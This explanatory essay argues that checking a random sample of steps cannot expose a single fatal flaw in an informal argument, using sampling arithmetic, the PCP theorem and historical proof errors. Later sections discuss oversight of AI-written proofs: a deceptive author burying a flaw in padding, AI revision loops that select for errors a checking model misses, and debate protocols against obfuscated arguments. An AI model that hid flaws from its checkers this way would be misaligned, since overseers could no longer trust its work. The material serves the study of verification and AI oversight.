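# Why informal arguments resist checking by random samples of their steps

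## What it means to spot-check an argument

Spot-checking an argument means checking a small random sample of its steps and judging the whole argument by the result. Auditors check invoices in a similar way, factories check light bulbs, and a reader short of time may well do the same with a long proof or policy analysis. The method suits invoices and light bulbs because the checker wants to know roughly what share of the items is bad, and a random sample is a good way to estimate a share. But the reader of an argument usually wants to know whether it contains any error that ruins it. If even one step in a thousand is ruinous, the conclusion has no more support than if half the steps were wrong.

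Spot-checking has become a more pressing matter now that AI systems write many of the arguments that people must judge. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that AI systems can produce candidate solutions to research problems faster than experts can review them. They cite the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning that people who release such solutions unverified push a great deal of work onto everyone else. Reviewers therefore have good reason to want a shortcut. Computer scientists have known of one for formal proofs since 1992, but it is much less clear that anything like it is available for arguments in ordinary language or ordinary mathematical prose.

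### Arguments and their steps

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), an argument is a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another, the conclusion. In a deductive argument, the premises are meant to support the conclusion completely. Such an argument is valid if the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true, and sound if the premises are also true. Other arguments are meant only to make their conclusions more probable. Most people argue this way most of the time, as a prosecutor does when inferring from the evidence that the defendant must have done it.

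A long argument is made up of steps. Each step is one inference, meaning a claim and the earlier claims or outside facts said to support it. That claim then becomes a premise for later steps. An argument is conjunctive if its conclusion needs every step to hold, as most mathematical proofs do. An argument is sturdier if it gives separate reasons for the same conclusion. If an engineer condemns a bridge because its cables have corroded, and separately because its foundations have shifted, an opponent who refutes the first reason must still refute the second.

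### A proof that 1 = 2

A well-known piece of schoolroom algebra shows how a conjunctive argument fails. Let a and b be two equal numbers, neither of them zero.

1. a = b (the premise)
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b² from both sides)
4. (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
5. a + b = b (divide both sides by a − b)
6. b + b = b (replace a with b)
7. 2b = b (add up the left side)
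8. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

Line 1 is the premise and the other seven lines are steps. Lines 2 and 3 each do the same thing to both sides of an equation, which keeps the sides equal. Line 4 factors both sides of line 3, the left as a difference of two squares and the right by taking out the common factor b. Line 6 uses the fact that a equals b, line 7 is addition, and line 8 divides by a nonzero number. Only line 5 is wrong. It divides by a − b, which is zero because a equals b, and division by zero has no meaning.

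If a and b both equal 1, the first four lines become 1 = 1, 1 = 1, 0 = 0 and 0 = 0. Line 5 and every line after it become 2 = 1. The last three lines are therefore false, but the steps that lead to them are valid, because each would yield a true claim if it started from one. A reader who happened to check lines 6, 7 and 8 would rightly find no error in those steps.

Those three steps have local validity, which line 5 lacks. A reader can judge each of them correct from the step and its stated premises alone. The AI theorist and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization*, describes a locally valid step in mathematics as one that in general turns true statements only into true statements, whatever one thinks of the final conclusion. His example of a step that fails this test, inferring y = z from xy = xz, is the same step that breaks the proof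 above. The conclusion is true when x is 2 and both y and z are 3. But when x is 0, y is 4 and z is 17, a true premise (0 = 0) leads to a false conclusion (4 = 17). In line 5, a − b takes the place of x.

### Fatal flaws and repairable slips

A fatal flaw is an error that leaves the conclusion unsupported, as opposed to a slip that any competent reader can repair. Suppose the proof had omitted the condition that a and b are not zero. Line 8 would then divide by a number that might be zero, but the author could fix this by adding the condition. Line 5 cannot be repaired, because it would need the condition that a − b is not zero, which contradicts line 1. A reader needs only lines 4 and 5 to see that the division in line 5 is unjustified, but also needs line 1 to see that the flaw is fatal.

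An unsupported conclusion may still be true. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 16/62 into 1/2. Readers who already believe a conclusion are perhaps the most likely to accept such a step.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) turned this distinction into instructions for an AI model that checks proofs. They had language models write and then check solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and asked the checking model to sort the issues it found into two classes. A critical error breaks the chain of logic, for example a miscalculation, or the inference from A > B and C > D to A − C > B − D. After finding one, the model was to skip every later step that relied on it. A justification gap is a place where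 the claim may well be right but the reasoning is incomplete, and there the model was to assume the claim and read on. Huang and Yang concede that the boundary of the second class is unclear, since a major gap that nobody can fill invalidates the whole proof, while a minor one may just be concise writing.

Nie and colleagues instead classify errors by their consequences. In their system, an error is substantial if it is real and invalidates the solution, and one substantial error is enough for rejection. When they ran the system on 11 OpenAI preprints about central problems in mathematics, it found nontrivial mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results still held after revision. These mistakes don't fit either definition well, because they were too subtle to count as slips that any reader could fix, but they weren't fatal. Whether an error is fatal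 depends on whether it can be repaired, and often nobody knows that until someone has tried.

### A defect of the format

In *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, the computer scientist Madhu Sudan (2009) asks whether a reviewer could read a few scattered sentences of a proof and be confident of hitting an error if the proof has one. A reviewer can't do this with proofs in their usual form. Sudan observes that one can write a "proof" of any assertion, true or false, that contains a single well-hidden error, and he gives the familiar proofs of 1 = 2 as examples.

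A few more valid steps lead from line 8 to whatever the author wishes to prove. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by any number x gives x = 0. Every number now equals zero, so every equation between numbers holds. Assertions that are not equations follow from the standard rule of logic that a contradiction implies anything. The author can also pad the text with harmless steps until the division by zero is one step in ten thousand, and a small random sample will then almost surely miss it.

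Sudan regards this as a shortcoming of how people write proofs, not of logic itself. Logic requires that a proof system admit the right theorems and that its proofs be easy to verify. These requirements don't determine what the proofs look like, so they don't determine where an error will show.

One alternative format comes from the theory of computation. Given an assertion and a limit on the length of its proof, a computer can write out a long list of conditions, called clauses, each involving three yes-or-no variables. Some choice of values satisfies all the clauses exactly when the assertion has a formal proof within the limit. A "proof" in this format is a list of values for the variables, and a critic can expose a bad one by pointing to one violated clause and the values of its three variables. But the violated clause can be hard to find. Some lists that cannot be fully satisfied can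 be given values that violate only one of their n clauses, so a reader who tests one clause at random has about a 1 in n chance of finding the error.

### The PCP theorem

In 1992 six computer scientists proved, in two papers, that a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker need read only a few randomly chosen bits of it, however long it is. This result is called the PCP theorem, after "probabilistically checkable proof". A correct proof always passes. If the claim is false, the checker has a fixed, sizeable chance of detecting an error. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* compares the proof to an enormous restaurant bill. A diner who doubts the total ordinarily has to add up every line, but there is always a way to reformat the bill so that a few queries are enough.

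The exact statement needs a little more apparatus. A verifier is an algorithm that receives a claim of length n and has access to a string of bits offered as its proof. It tosses a number of coins proportional to log n, uses the outcome to decide which bits of the string to look at, reads them, and accepts or rejects. Both its running time and the length of the string grow no faster than some fixed power of n. The theorem covers every type of claim in the class NP, which means claims that, when true, have a reasonably short certificate that a computer can check quickly. As Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, formulates it, every such type of claim has a verifier that reads a constant number of bits, the same number for all n, and meets two conditions:

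- If the claim is true, there is a string that the verifier accepts with probability 1.
- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever string anyone offers.

The theorem is written NP = PCP(log n, 1), where log n stands for the number of coin tosses and 1 for the constant number of bits read. It applies to mathematics because "this statement has a proof of at most N symbols in standard set theory" is an NP claim. A "false" claim here is therefore one that has no formal proof of at most N symbols.

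The verifier can lower the failure rate of one half by repeating the test with fresh coin tosses. Arora estimates that after reading 300 bits it would accept a false claim with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Johan Håstad later showed that a single test can catch false claims about half the time by reading just three bits, if it is allowed a small chance of rejecting a correct proof. That chance can be made as small as one likes.

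Much of the theorem's strength comes from the fact that it covers "whatever string anyone offers". Requiring authors to copy each line of a proof many times would not help, since, as Arora remarks, someone with a false proof could hand in a text without the extra copies of the bad line. The actual constructions use ideas from the theory of error-correcting codes, which spread each piece of a message over the whole of its encoded form.

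None of this applies to proofs as people write them. Arora notes that the rewriting needs a proof in a formal axiomatic system, where every symbol has a fixed meaning and every step follows a fixed rule. Journal articles are not written that way, and legal opinions could hardly be. Someone can first translate a journal proof into a formal language, although Nie and colleagues still describe this as costly for research mathematics, and checking a few random bits then tests the translation rather than the original article. Reviewers can still find errors without the rewriting. Sudan thanks his for catching mathematical errors in an earlier draft of his article, which he notes was not written as a PCP.

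### Four premises

The claim that informal arguments resist spot-checking itself depends on four premises all being true, so a critic may attack any of them.

1. One flaw can be fatal. If nearly all errors in long arguments were repairable, or if most conclusions had several independent supports, then an estimate of the share of bad steps would tell the reader most of what matters.
2. Random samples miss a lone flaw. This holds when the trouble sits in one step or a few. It is less secure if authors who make one fatal error tend to make others nearby.
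3. Informal steps lack a fixed test of validity. Algebra has a rule about dividing by zero that settles line 5. There is no comparable rule for the step from "the witness had no motive to lie" to "the witness told the truth", and a new fact can undermine that step while its premise remains true.
4. No known encoding repairs this. The PCP theorem starts from steps that a computer can test. Many informal steps rest on a black-box judgement, or oracle: a source of verdicts that one can question but whose inner working nobody can write down as a formula, such as a physician's opinion on whether an employee is fit for work. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, report that when a computation consults an oracle, a verifier that does much less work than the computation itself cannot in general check the result. Existing schemes get around the obstacle with an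 extra assumption. Some suppose an honest opponent who argues the other side, others a conclusion that would survive a few wrong verdicts, and Chiesa and colleagues themselves suppose a trusted party who signs each verdict.

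## How likely a random sample is to miss one flawed step

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which contains a fatal flaw, and a reader checks 20 steps chosen at random. Suppose also, for now, that the reader always recognises a flaw on seeing it. Every step is equally likely to be in the sample, so the reader finds the flaw with probability 20/1,000, or 2%. In general, a random sample of k steps out of n includes a single flawed step with probability k/n. The reader would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

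Sampling works much better when there are many flaws. If m of the n steps are flawed, a randomly chosen step is sound with probability 1 − m/n, and all k steps in the sample are sound with probability of about (1 − m/n)^k. The reader therefore finds at least one flaw with a probability of about

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

The formula is approximate because it assumes a reader could pick the same step twice. With 100 flaws it gives 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The exact figures for an argument of 1,000 steps follow.

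| Flawed steps | Chance that 20 random steps include one | Steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 2 | 4% | 777 |
| 10 | 18% | 258 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 |

If a tenth of the steps are flawed, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including a flawed one, whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million. If only one of a million steps is flawed, the same chance of finding it requires checking 950,000 steps.

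### What follows from a clean sample

Suppose the reader checks 20 steps and finds all of them sound. The reader can then be 95% confident that at most about 14% of the steps are flawed, because a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. In an argument of 1,000 steps, that limit still allows well over 100 flaws, and a conjunctive argument fails if even one step is flawed.

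A bound of this kind is useful to an auditor. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, describes an auditor who checks every twentieth item in a population of 1,000. If those 50 items contain overstatements of $3,000, the auditor can project an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population. The auditor then compares the projection with the "tolerable misstatement", the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. In another example, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, so a projected error of $10,000 is reassuring.

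The standard tells auditors to examine an item individually, instead of relying on a sample, when the risk of leaving it out is not justified. It gives the example of items that could exceed the tolerable misstatement on their own. Any step in a conjunctive argument may be such an item, since one fatal flaw is enough to make the argument fail, so by the same rule the reader should check every step.

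Finding no flaw in a small random sample barely changes the probability that an argument has a single flaw. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that a 1,000-step argument has exactly one flaw, and otherwise that it has none. The reader checks 20 steps at random and finds them all sound. This would happen 98% of the time if the argument had one flaw, and always if it had none. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw is now 0.49/(0.49 + 0.50), or about 49.5%. To bring it down to 5%, the reader would have to check 948 steps. The same sample is much stronger evidence against many flaws. If the reader had instead thought it 50% likely that the argument had 100 flaws, and otherwise none, the 20 sound steps would have cut that probability to about 11%.

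*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) quotes Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, as saying that proofs are wrong "half the time", which would fit a starting probability of 50%. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports lower figures from an automated check of more than 65,000 mathematics papers, which found errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field. These figures depend on what the software could detect, and some of the errors it found may not be fatal. If a reader took 11.4%, the rate for dynamical systems, as the probability that an argument has a single flawed step, checking 20 random steps out of 1,000 and finding no flaw would lower that probability only to 11.2%.

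### Checkers who miss flaws and raise false alarms

Real checkers often miss errors in the steps they read. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested a checker built from GPT-5, which caught 60% of 90 errors planted in copies of five AI papers. If a checker recognises a flaw with probability d, the chance of finding a lone flaw falls from k/n to dk/n. When d is 60%, the 2% chance in the example becomes 1.2%, and reading all 1,000 steps gives only a 60% chance. These rates come from systems that read whole papers, and a checker who concentrates on one step at a time may do better.

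Adding more checkers helps, but less than it would if they missed errors independently. When Litvak pooled the output of all eleven systems on the leaderboard, the number of errors caught rose to 93 out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently, they would all have missed the same error only about once in 6,500 cases. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper, such as its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. *AS 2315* similarly warns auditors that they cannot find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones.

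Checkers also object to some sound steps. If a checker wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, a sample of 20 sound steps will produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a flaw until someone has investigated it. A reader who thought the argument had a 50% chance of containing a flaw should raise that to only about 51% after the checker objects to anything in the sample, even if the checker never misses a real flaw. Checking every step doesn't remove the problem, since the same checker would raise about 20 false alarms over 1,000 steps. Someone must then separate these from the one real flaw, and people may disagree about which objections to an informal argument are right.

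The rate of false alarms is harder to estimate than the rate of misses. Human experts reviewed 316 mistakes reported by Bianchi and colleagues' checker and rejected 53. This gives the share of reported mistakes that were false, but not how often the checker flags a sound step. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, though each system made between 125 and 704 comments on the ten papers.

### How small error rates add up

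A reader can also use the author's reliability to estimate how likely an argument is to be free of errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the standard result that if each of N steps has an independent probability ε of being wrong, and the answer is right only if every step is, then the answer is right with probability (1 − ε)^N. An author who gets 99.9% of steps right will complete 1,000 of them without error only about 37% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 0.004%, as Kontorovich (2025) calculates in *The Shape of Math To Come*. In analytic number theory, Kontorovich's field, one wrong minus sign deep inside a long argument can invalidate the main result.

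Checking a few steps barely raises the chance that the whole argument is sound. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 36.8%. If a reader confirms 20 steps, that chance rises only to 37.5%, because 980 remain unchecked.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume observed that people make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics. He concluded that a reasoner should consider how often similar reasoning has gone wrong before, and so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Nobody is certain of a long sum, he argued, even though it consists only of additions of two numbers. If each of those were certain, the sum would be too, so even the small additions must carry some doubt.

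Hume then argued that the reasoner's estimate of their own reliability is also fallible, as is any estimate of that estimate, and that each new doubt must weaken the original belief until nothing remains of it. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, accepts the first part of the argument but rejects this regress. One objection, which goes back to Hume's critic Thomas Reid, is that someone who rechecks their reliability and gets a favourable answer should become more confident. Millican's main objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep rechecking. Someone who solves quadratic equations correctly 95% of the time, and would lose $1,000 by a mistake, has good reason to use that figure when buying insurance, but they have almost no records from which to judge how well they estimate such figures.

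Millican suggests that Hume may have been thinking of the wrong kind of probability. Each prediction added to an accumulator bet makes a win less likely, because the gambler wins only if every prediction comes true. When several witnesses support the same claim, each added witness usually makes the claim more likely. The steps of a conjunctive argument, which must all be correct, are like the predictions, while repeated checks of one step are more like the witnesses. This objection to Hume's regress therefore does not apply to the way errors compound from step to step. Hume himself wrote that a mathematician grows more confident each time he goes through a proof, and still more so when his friends approve of it.

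The idea that conviction wears away link by link comes from an earlier section of the *Treatise*, *Of Unphilosophical Probability*. Hume says there that a long chain of arguments convinces people less than a short one, even if every link is perfectly good. He makes an exception for historical records that have passed through many printers and copyists, because those links are all of one kind and "after we know one we know all of them". Sampling relies on much the same assumption, that the steps are alike. This is reasonable for a thousand similar copies, but less so for a proof in which one step is routine algebra and the next is a new idea.

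### Objections to the compounding formula

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often aren't. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which studies AI models on long tasks, derives a similar formula but notes that real models' accuracy varies from step to step and that they may correct their own mistakes. Clustered errors can make a large difference. Suppose 1,000-step arguments contain one error on average, but one in ten contains ten errors and the rest contain none. Then 90% are flawless, compared with 37% if errors were independent, and a random sample of 20 steps has an 18% chance of exposing a flawed one.

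Many errors are also repairable. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, incorrect proofs of correct statements are too common to catalogue. If only one error in ten is fatal, an author who gets 99.9% of steps right will produce a 1,000-step argument with no fatal flaw about 90% of the time. Those odds favor the argument, but they don't make a spot-check any more likely to find a fatal flaw when there is one.

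Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, object that real proofs are networks, not chains. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a single chain of 1,000 steps fails 63% of the time, but two independent chains of 500 steps to the same conclusion both fail about 15% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo mapped the dependencies in 48 computer-assisted proofs and four human texts, and modelled how belief might spread through them, from premises to conclusions and back. Even with errors in one step out of 100, the average degree of belief in the conclusion was above 90% in every network for which they reported it. One of these was Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of metaphysics set out like geometry, and few philosophers would call its conclusions proved. Viteri and DeDeo stress that the model describes how people come to believe things, and that people can come to believe false things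 in the same way.

Voting on each step can also keep errors from piling up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), an AI system generates several answers for each step and accepts one only when it leads every other answer by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can in theory handle a million steps even when single answers are wrong nearly one time in ten. But it tests every step, and it works only if the correct answer reliably wins each vote.

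### Where the flaws come from

How well a spot-check works also depends on why the flaws are there. It works best on random slips, because there tend to be several of them. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect the results. AI systems make slips too. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes wrong proofs that fail at trivial steps. In one example, GPT-5.2 rejected a step from its own proof when asked about it later, and rated the error as trivial. If 5 of 1,000 steps contain slips, a 20-step sample has only about a 10% chance of including one, but a reader who finds one has reason to read further.

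Other flaws survive because an author revised the argument until reviewers stopped objecting. A draft of 1,000 steps might contain 95 blatant flaws and five subtle ones. On each reading, a reviewer catches a blatant flaw 90% of the time and a subtle one 10% of the time, and the author corrects whatever the reviewer finds. After three rounds, almost all the blatant flaws are gone, but on average between three and four subtle ones remain. A spot-check of 20 random steps by the same reviewer would have exposed a flaw in the first draft about 83% of the time. It would expose one in the revised draft less than 1% of the time, even though the argument is almost certainly still flawed.

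The author in this example need not be dishonest. Anyone who revised Litvak's papers until the AI reviewers reported no more planted errors would have fixed 93 and left the seven omissions. Systems such as Huang and Yang's, in which one AI model revises a proof until another accepts it, select for errors that the checking model misses. Kontorovich quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who is less willing to read AI-written papers closely because they were written to be plausible rather than to state what their author believed.

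When a reader samples steps at random, a deceptive author can't know which ones will be checked, so no place to hide a flaw is safer than another. A reader who chooses where to look may do better, but loses this guarantee. Even against random sampling, the author can bury a single flaw in padding, as in the proof that 1 = 2, and make it hard to recognise. Checking more steps helps only in proportion. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* notes that when a formal proof is tested at random, k tests are roughly k times as likely as one to catch a rare error. A reader could correctly conclude from the sample that about 99.9% of the steps are sound, and the argument's conclusion could still be false.

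## Mathematical proofs that failed at a single step

Mathematicians have sometimes accepted a proof for years or decades before anyone noticed that one of its steps was wrong. The six cases below date from 1879 to 2026. In some, the theorem was true and only needed a better proof, while in others it was false.

### Kempe's colour swaps

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Countries that meet only at a point may have the same colour. The proof stood for eleven years.

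Kempe started from the fact that every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. He then supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and considered the smallest of them. In that map, he set aside a country P with at most five neighbours. The rest of the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. If P's neighbours use three colours or fewer, P can take an unused one. If they use all four, some of them must change colour before P can be coloured.

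Kempe recoloured countries using what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. A red-green chain consists of a red country and every red or green country that a traveller could reach from it without entering a blue or yellow one. Swapping red and green throughout the chain can't cause a clash, because every country bordering the chain is blue or yellow.

The proof correctly handles the case where P has four neighbours. Suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow in clockwise order. If the red–green chain from the red neighbour doesn't reach the green one, swapping the chain's colours turns the red neighbour green and leaves red free for P. If the chain reaches the green neighbour, it forms a closed ring with P, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No blue–yellow chain can cross that ring, so a blue–yellow swap starting from the blue neighbour turns it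 yellow, leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, and frees blue for P.

The flaw is in the case where P has five neighbours, which in clockwise order are A (red), B (blue), C (green), D (yellow) and E (blue). If the red–green chain from A misses C, or the red–yellow chain from A misses D, one swap frees red as before. Otherwise, each chain forms a ring with P. The red–green ring cuts B off from D, so a blue–yellow swap can turn B yellow without changing D. The red–yellow ring cuts E off from C, so a blue–green swap can turn E green without changing C. Kempe made both swaps and concluded that P no longer had a blue neighbour.

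Each swap is safe by itself, but making one can break the ring that makes the other safe. The English mathematician Percy Heawood showed this in 1890 with a map of 25 countries, though a map of nine is enough. In the smaller map, P borders A, B, C, D and E, and the other borders are as follows.

| Country | Colour | Borders, apart from P |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | B, E, F, G |
| B | blue | A, C, F |
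| C | green | B, D, F, H |
| D | yellow | C, E, G, H |
| E | blue | A, D, G |
| F | yellow | A, B, C, G, H |
| G | green | A, D, E, F, H |
| H | red | C, D, F, G |

The red–green chain A–G–H–C joins A to C, and the red–yellow chain A–F–H–D joins A to D, so Kempe's method requires both swaps. The blue–yellow chain from B contains only B and F, and swapping it turns F blue. The blue–green chain from E contains only E and G, and swapping it turns G blue. But F and G share a border, so they can't both be blue. Recomputing the second chain after the first swap also fails. Once F is blue, the blue–green chain from E runs through G and F to C, so the second swap turns C blue and P still has a blue neighbour.

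This map can be coloured with four colours by making P and F red, A and D blue, B, E and H green, and C and G yellow. Heawood had refuted a step of Kempe's proof, not the theorem, and he used the sound part of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, as Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren’t What They Used to Be* recounts.

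Kempe wrongly assumed that the two swaps could be combined. The mistake was easy to miss because the same method works for four neighbours and each swap is correct on its own. A reader who spot-checked either swap would have been right to approve it.

### A reviewer's question to Andrew Wiles

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Nautilus' *How Math’s Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015), a journal editor divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months checking every step of his portion with a colleague, Luc Illusie. Whenever they couldn't follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who supplied a fix. In late August one of Wiles's explanations didn't satisfy them, and when Wiles looked again he saw that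 they had found an error.

The faulty step concerned a Selmer group, an algebraic object whose size Wiles needed to bound. He claimed he could do this by extending a method due to Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach. The claim was plausible because the method had worked on related problems. But the method depends on an elaborate construction called an Euler system, which Wiles had not completed for his own case.

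The repair looked straightforward at first, but Wiles could not make it. He asked his former student Richard Taylor for help, and they worked through the spring and summer of 1994 without success. That September, close to giving up, Wiles took a last look at why his method had failed and realised that an approach he had abandoned three years earlier would work instead. He and Taylor completed the proof within weeks and published it in May 1995. Anthropic, whose AI model Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 2026, credits the discovery of the flaw to a reviewer's question.

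The error was fatal to Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as written, but neither he nor Katz could have known that when they first saw it. Katz had raised several other queries, and Wiles had resolved each by email. Someone who checked one of the manuscript's six portions at random would have had a one-in-six chance of choosing the portion with the error, and would then have needed Katz's patience and access to Wiles to find it.

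### Theorems that fell to counterexamples

Around 1990 the mathematicians Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published what they believed was a proof of Alexander Grothendieck's idea connecting homotopy types with ∞-groupoids. A homotopy type is what remains of the shape of a space when one ignores stretching and bending. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic structure that records points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on without end. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that ∞-groupoids of a comparatively rigid kind could represent every homotopy type.

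In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper that implied the claim was false. His counterexample was an ordinary sphere, whose homotopy type no ∞-groupoid of the rigid kind can represent. Yet Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) explains that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply.

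Voevodsky thinks the question stayed open for two reasons. First, Simpson had not shown where the mistake was. When a proof and a counterexample contradict each other, at least one of them contains a bad step, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The second reason was reputation. Simpson's paper made other researchers wary of using the theorem, but nobody challenged its authors.

Voevodsky later told Nautilus that he and Kapranov had proved an assertion in all the difficult cases, but that it was false in the simple case, which they "never bothered to check". No repair could save the main theorem. A reader who sampled the steps on the page would have had little chance of finding this error, because it was in a case that the authors had not worked through.

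A theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961 lasted even longer. It concerns an infinite sequence of algebraic objects, each with a map to the one before it. If the objects are groups, their limit consists of sequences of elements, one from each group, that match up under the maps. Taking the limit can lose information, and a quantity called lim¹ measures how much. For groups, lim¹ is zero whenever the sequence meets the Mittag-Leffler condition, which roughly requires that the part of each group reached from further and further along the sequence eventually stops shrinking. Roos claimed the same for any abelian category, a general setting for this sort of algebra, in which infinite products behave well.

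In 2002, Amnon Neeman published a counterexample to the 1961 result. Bernstein's *Proof errors*, a list of sources that point out mistakes in published proofs, quotes Neeman's remark that many people had "known and used" the result. Their trust is understandable, because the claim is true for groups, where one can prove it by choosing elements one after another. Objects in a general abelian category need not have elements to choose, so the same proof doesn't automatically carry over.

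Neeman's counterexample, like Simpson's, shows that the theorem is false but doesn't identify the faulty step. Roos's proof must contain a step that fails in the category Neeman constructed, but that step may be valid in more familiar ones. Roos proved in 2006 that the theorem is true if the category also has a set of generators, which are objects that together can distinguish any two different maps. The category of modules over a ring, probably the most familiar example, has such a set, so anyone who had applied the false theorem to it would have reached a true conclusion and had no reason to suspect a problem.

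### A misquoted isomorphism

In 1965 Norbert Roby published a construction that later became important in arithmetic geometry. It involves divided powers, expressions that behave like xⁿ/n! even where division by n! is impossible. Roby started with a module M, which is like a vector space except that its scalars come from a ring R. From it he built an algebra, Γ_R(M), and set out to prove that certain elements of this algebra have divided powers. The claim about divided powers is hard to prove, even though the algebra is easy to define.

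Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, trace the mistake to the proof of Roby's Lemma 8. There Roby changed the scalars from R to another ring S, and claimed that

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M)

The symbol ⊗ stands here for the operation that changes the scalars, and ≅ means that the two sides have the same structure. The correct statement is

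S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M)

Roby misquoted a theorem that he had proved correctly in an earlier paper, omitting the required change of scalars inside the brackets. He then used the wrong version to transfer divided powers from one algebra to another. The step would have looked like a routine appeal to an established result, and a reader would have had to remember the theorem exactly or look it up to judge it.

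The error went unnoticed for 59 years, until 2024, when mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard were translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Wheeler (2024) quotes a summary of a *New Scientist* report that credits the discovery to Antoine Chambert-Loir, who was working on the translation. Bernstein lists a December 2024 post by Buzzard, which says that Lemma 8 "seems to be false".

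Roby's main theorem still holds. In an appendix to a 1978 book, Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched an argument that avoids the mistake, although Buzzard's post also mentions errors in that appendix. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández published a repair in December 2025. They kept Roby's main idea of reducing the general problem to a simpler one about modules over the integers. Their Lean file for this part of the argument is about 900 lines long. The computer check was still incomplete when they published the repair, because they had entered one of the propositions it relies on as an axiom, without proving it.

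### A faulty condition in a theorem about AI debate

The most recent of the six errors concerns a proposed method for checking arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a contest in which one AI system breaks a problem into subclaims and another estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The contest is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are known to contain a flawed step that neither their author nor their critic can find.

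The main result has two parts. First, an honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that the conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities given to the subclaims. Second, an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. Both parts depend on formal conditions, and the theorem as first published, which stood for about a year, failed because of how the paper defined one of them. A footnote in the July 2026 version explains the problem and credits that version's last three authors with finding and fixing it.

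A flaw in a definition is easy to overlook because a definition doesn't look like a claim. Readers tend to accept it as a choice of words and save their scepticism for the steps that follow. But those steps work only if the definition has the consequences the authors expect. Someone who checks a few of those steps using the definition's intended meaning, rather than its exact wording, may find nothing wrong.

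### How the errors came to light

| Proof | Made public | Error found | How | What became of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four colours | 1879 | 1890 | Counterexample to a step | True; new proof in 1976 |
| Wiles, Fermat's Last Theorem | 1993 | 1993 | Line-by-line reading | True; repaired in 1994 |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, ∞-groupoids | About 1990 | 1998, accepted by Voevodsky in 2013 | Counterexample to the theorem | False |
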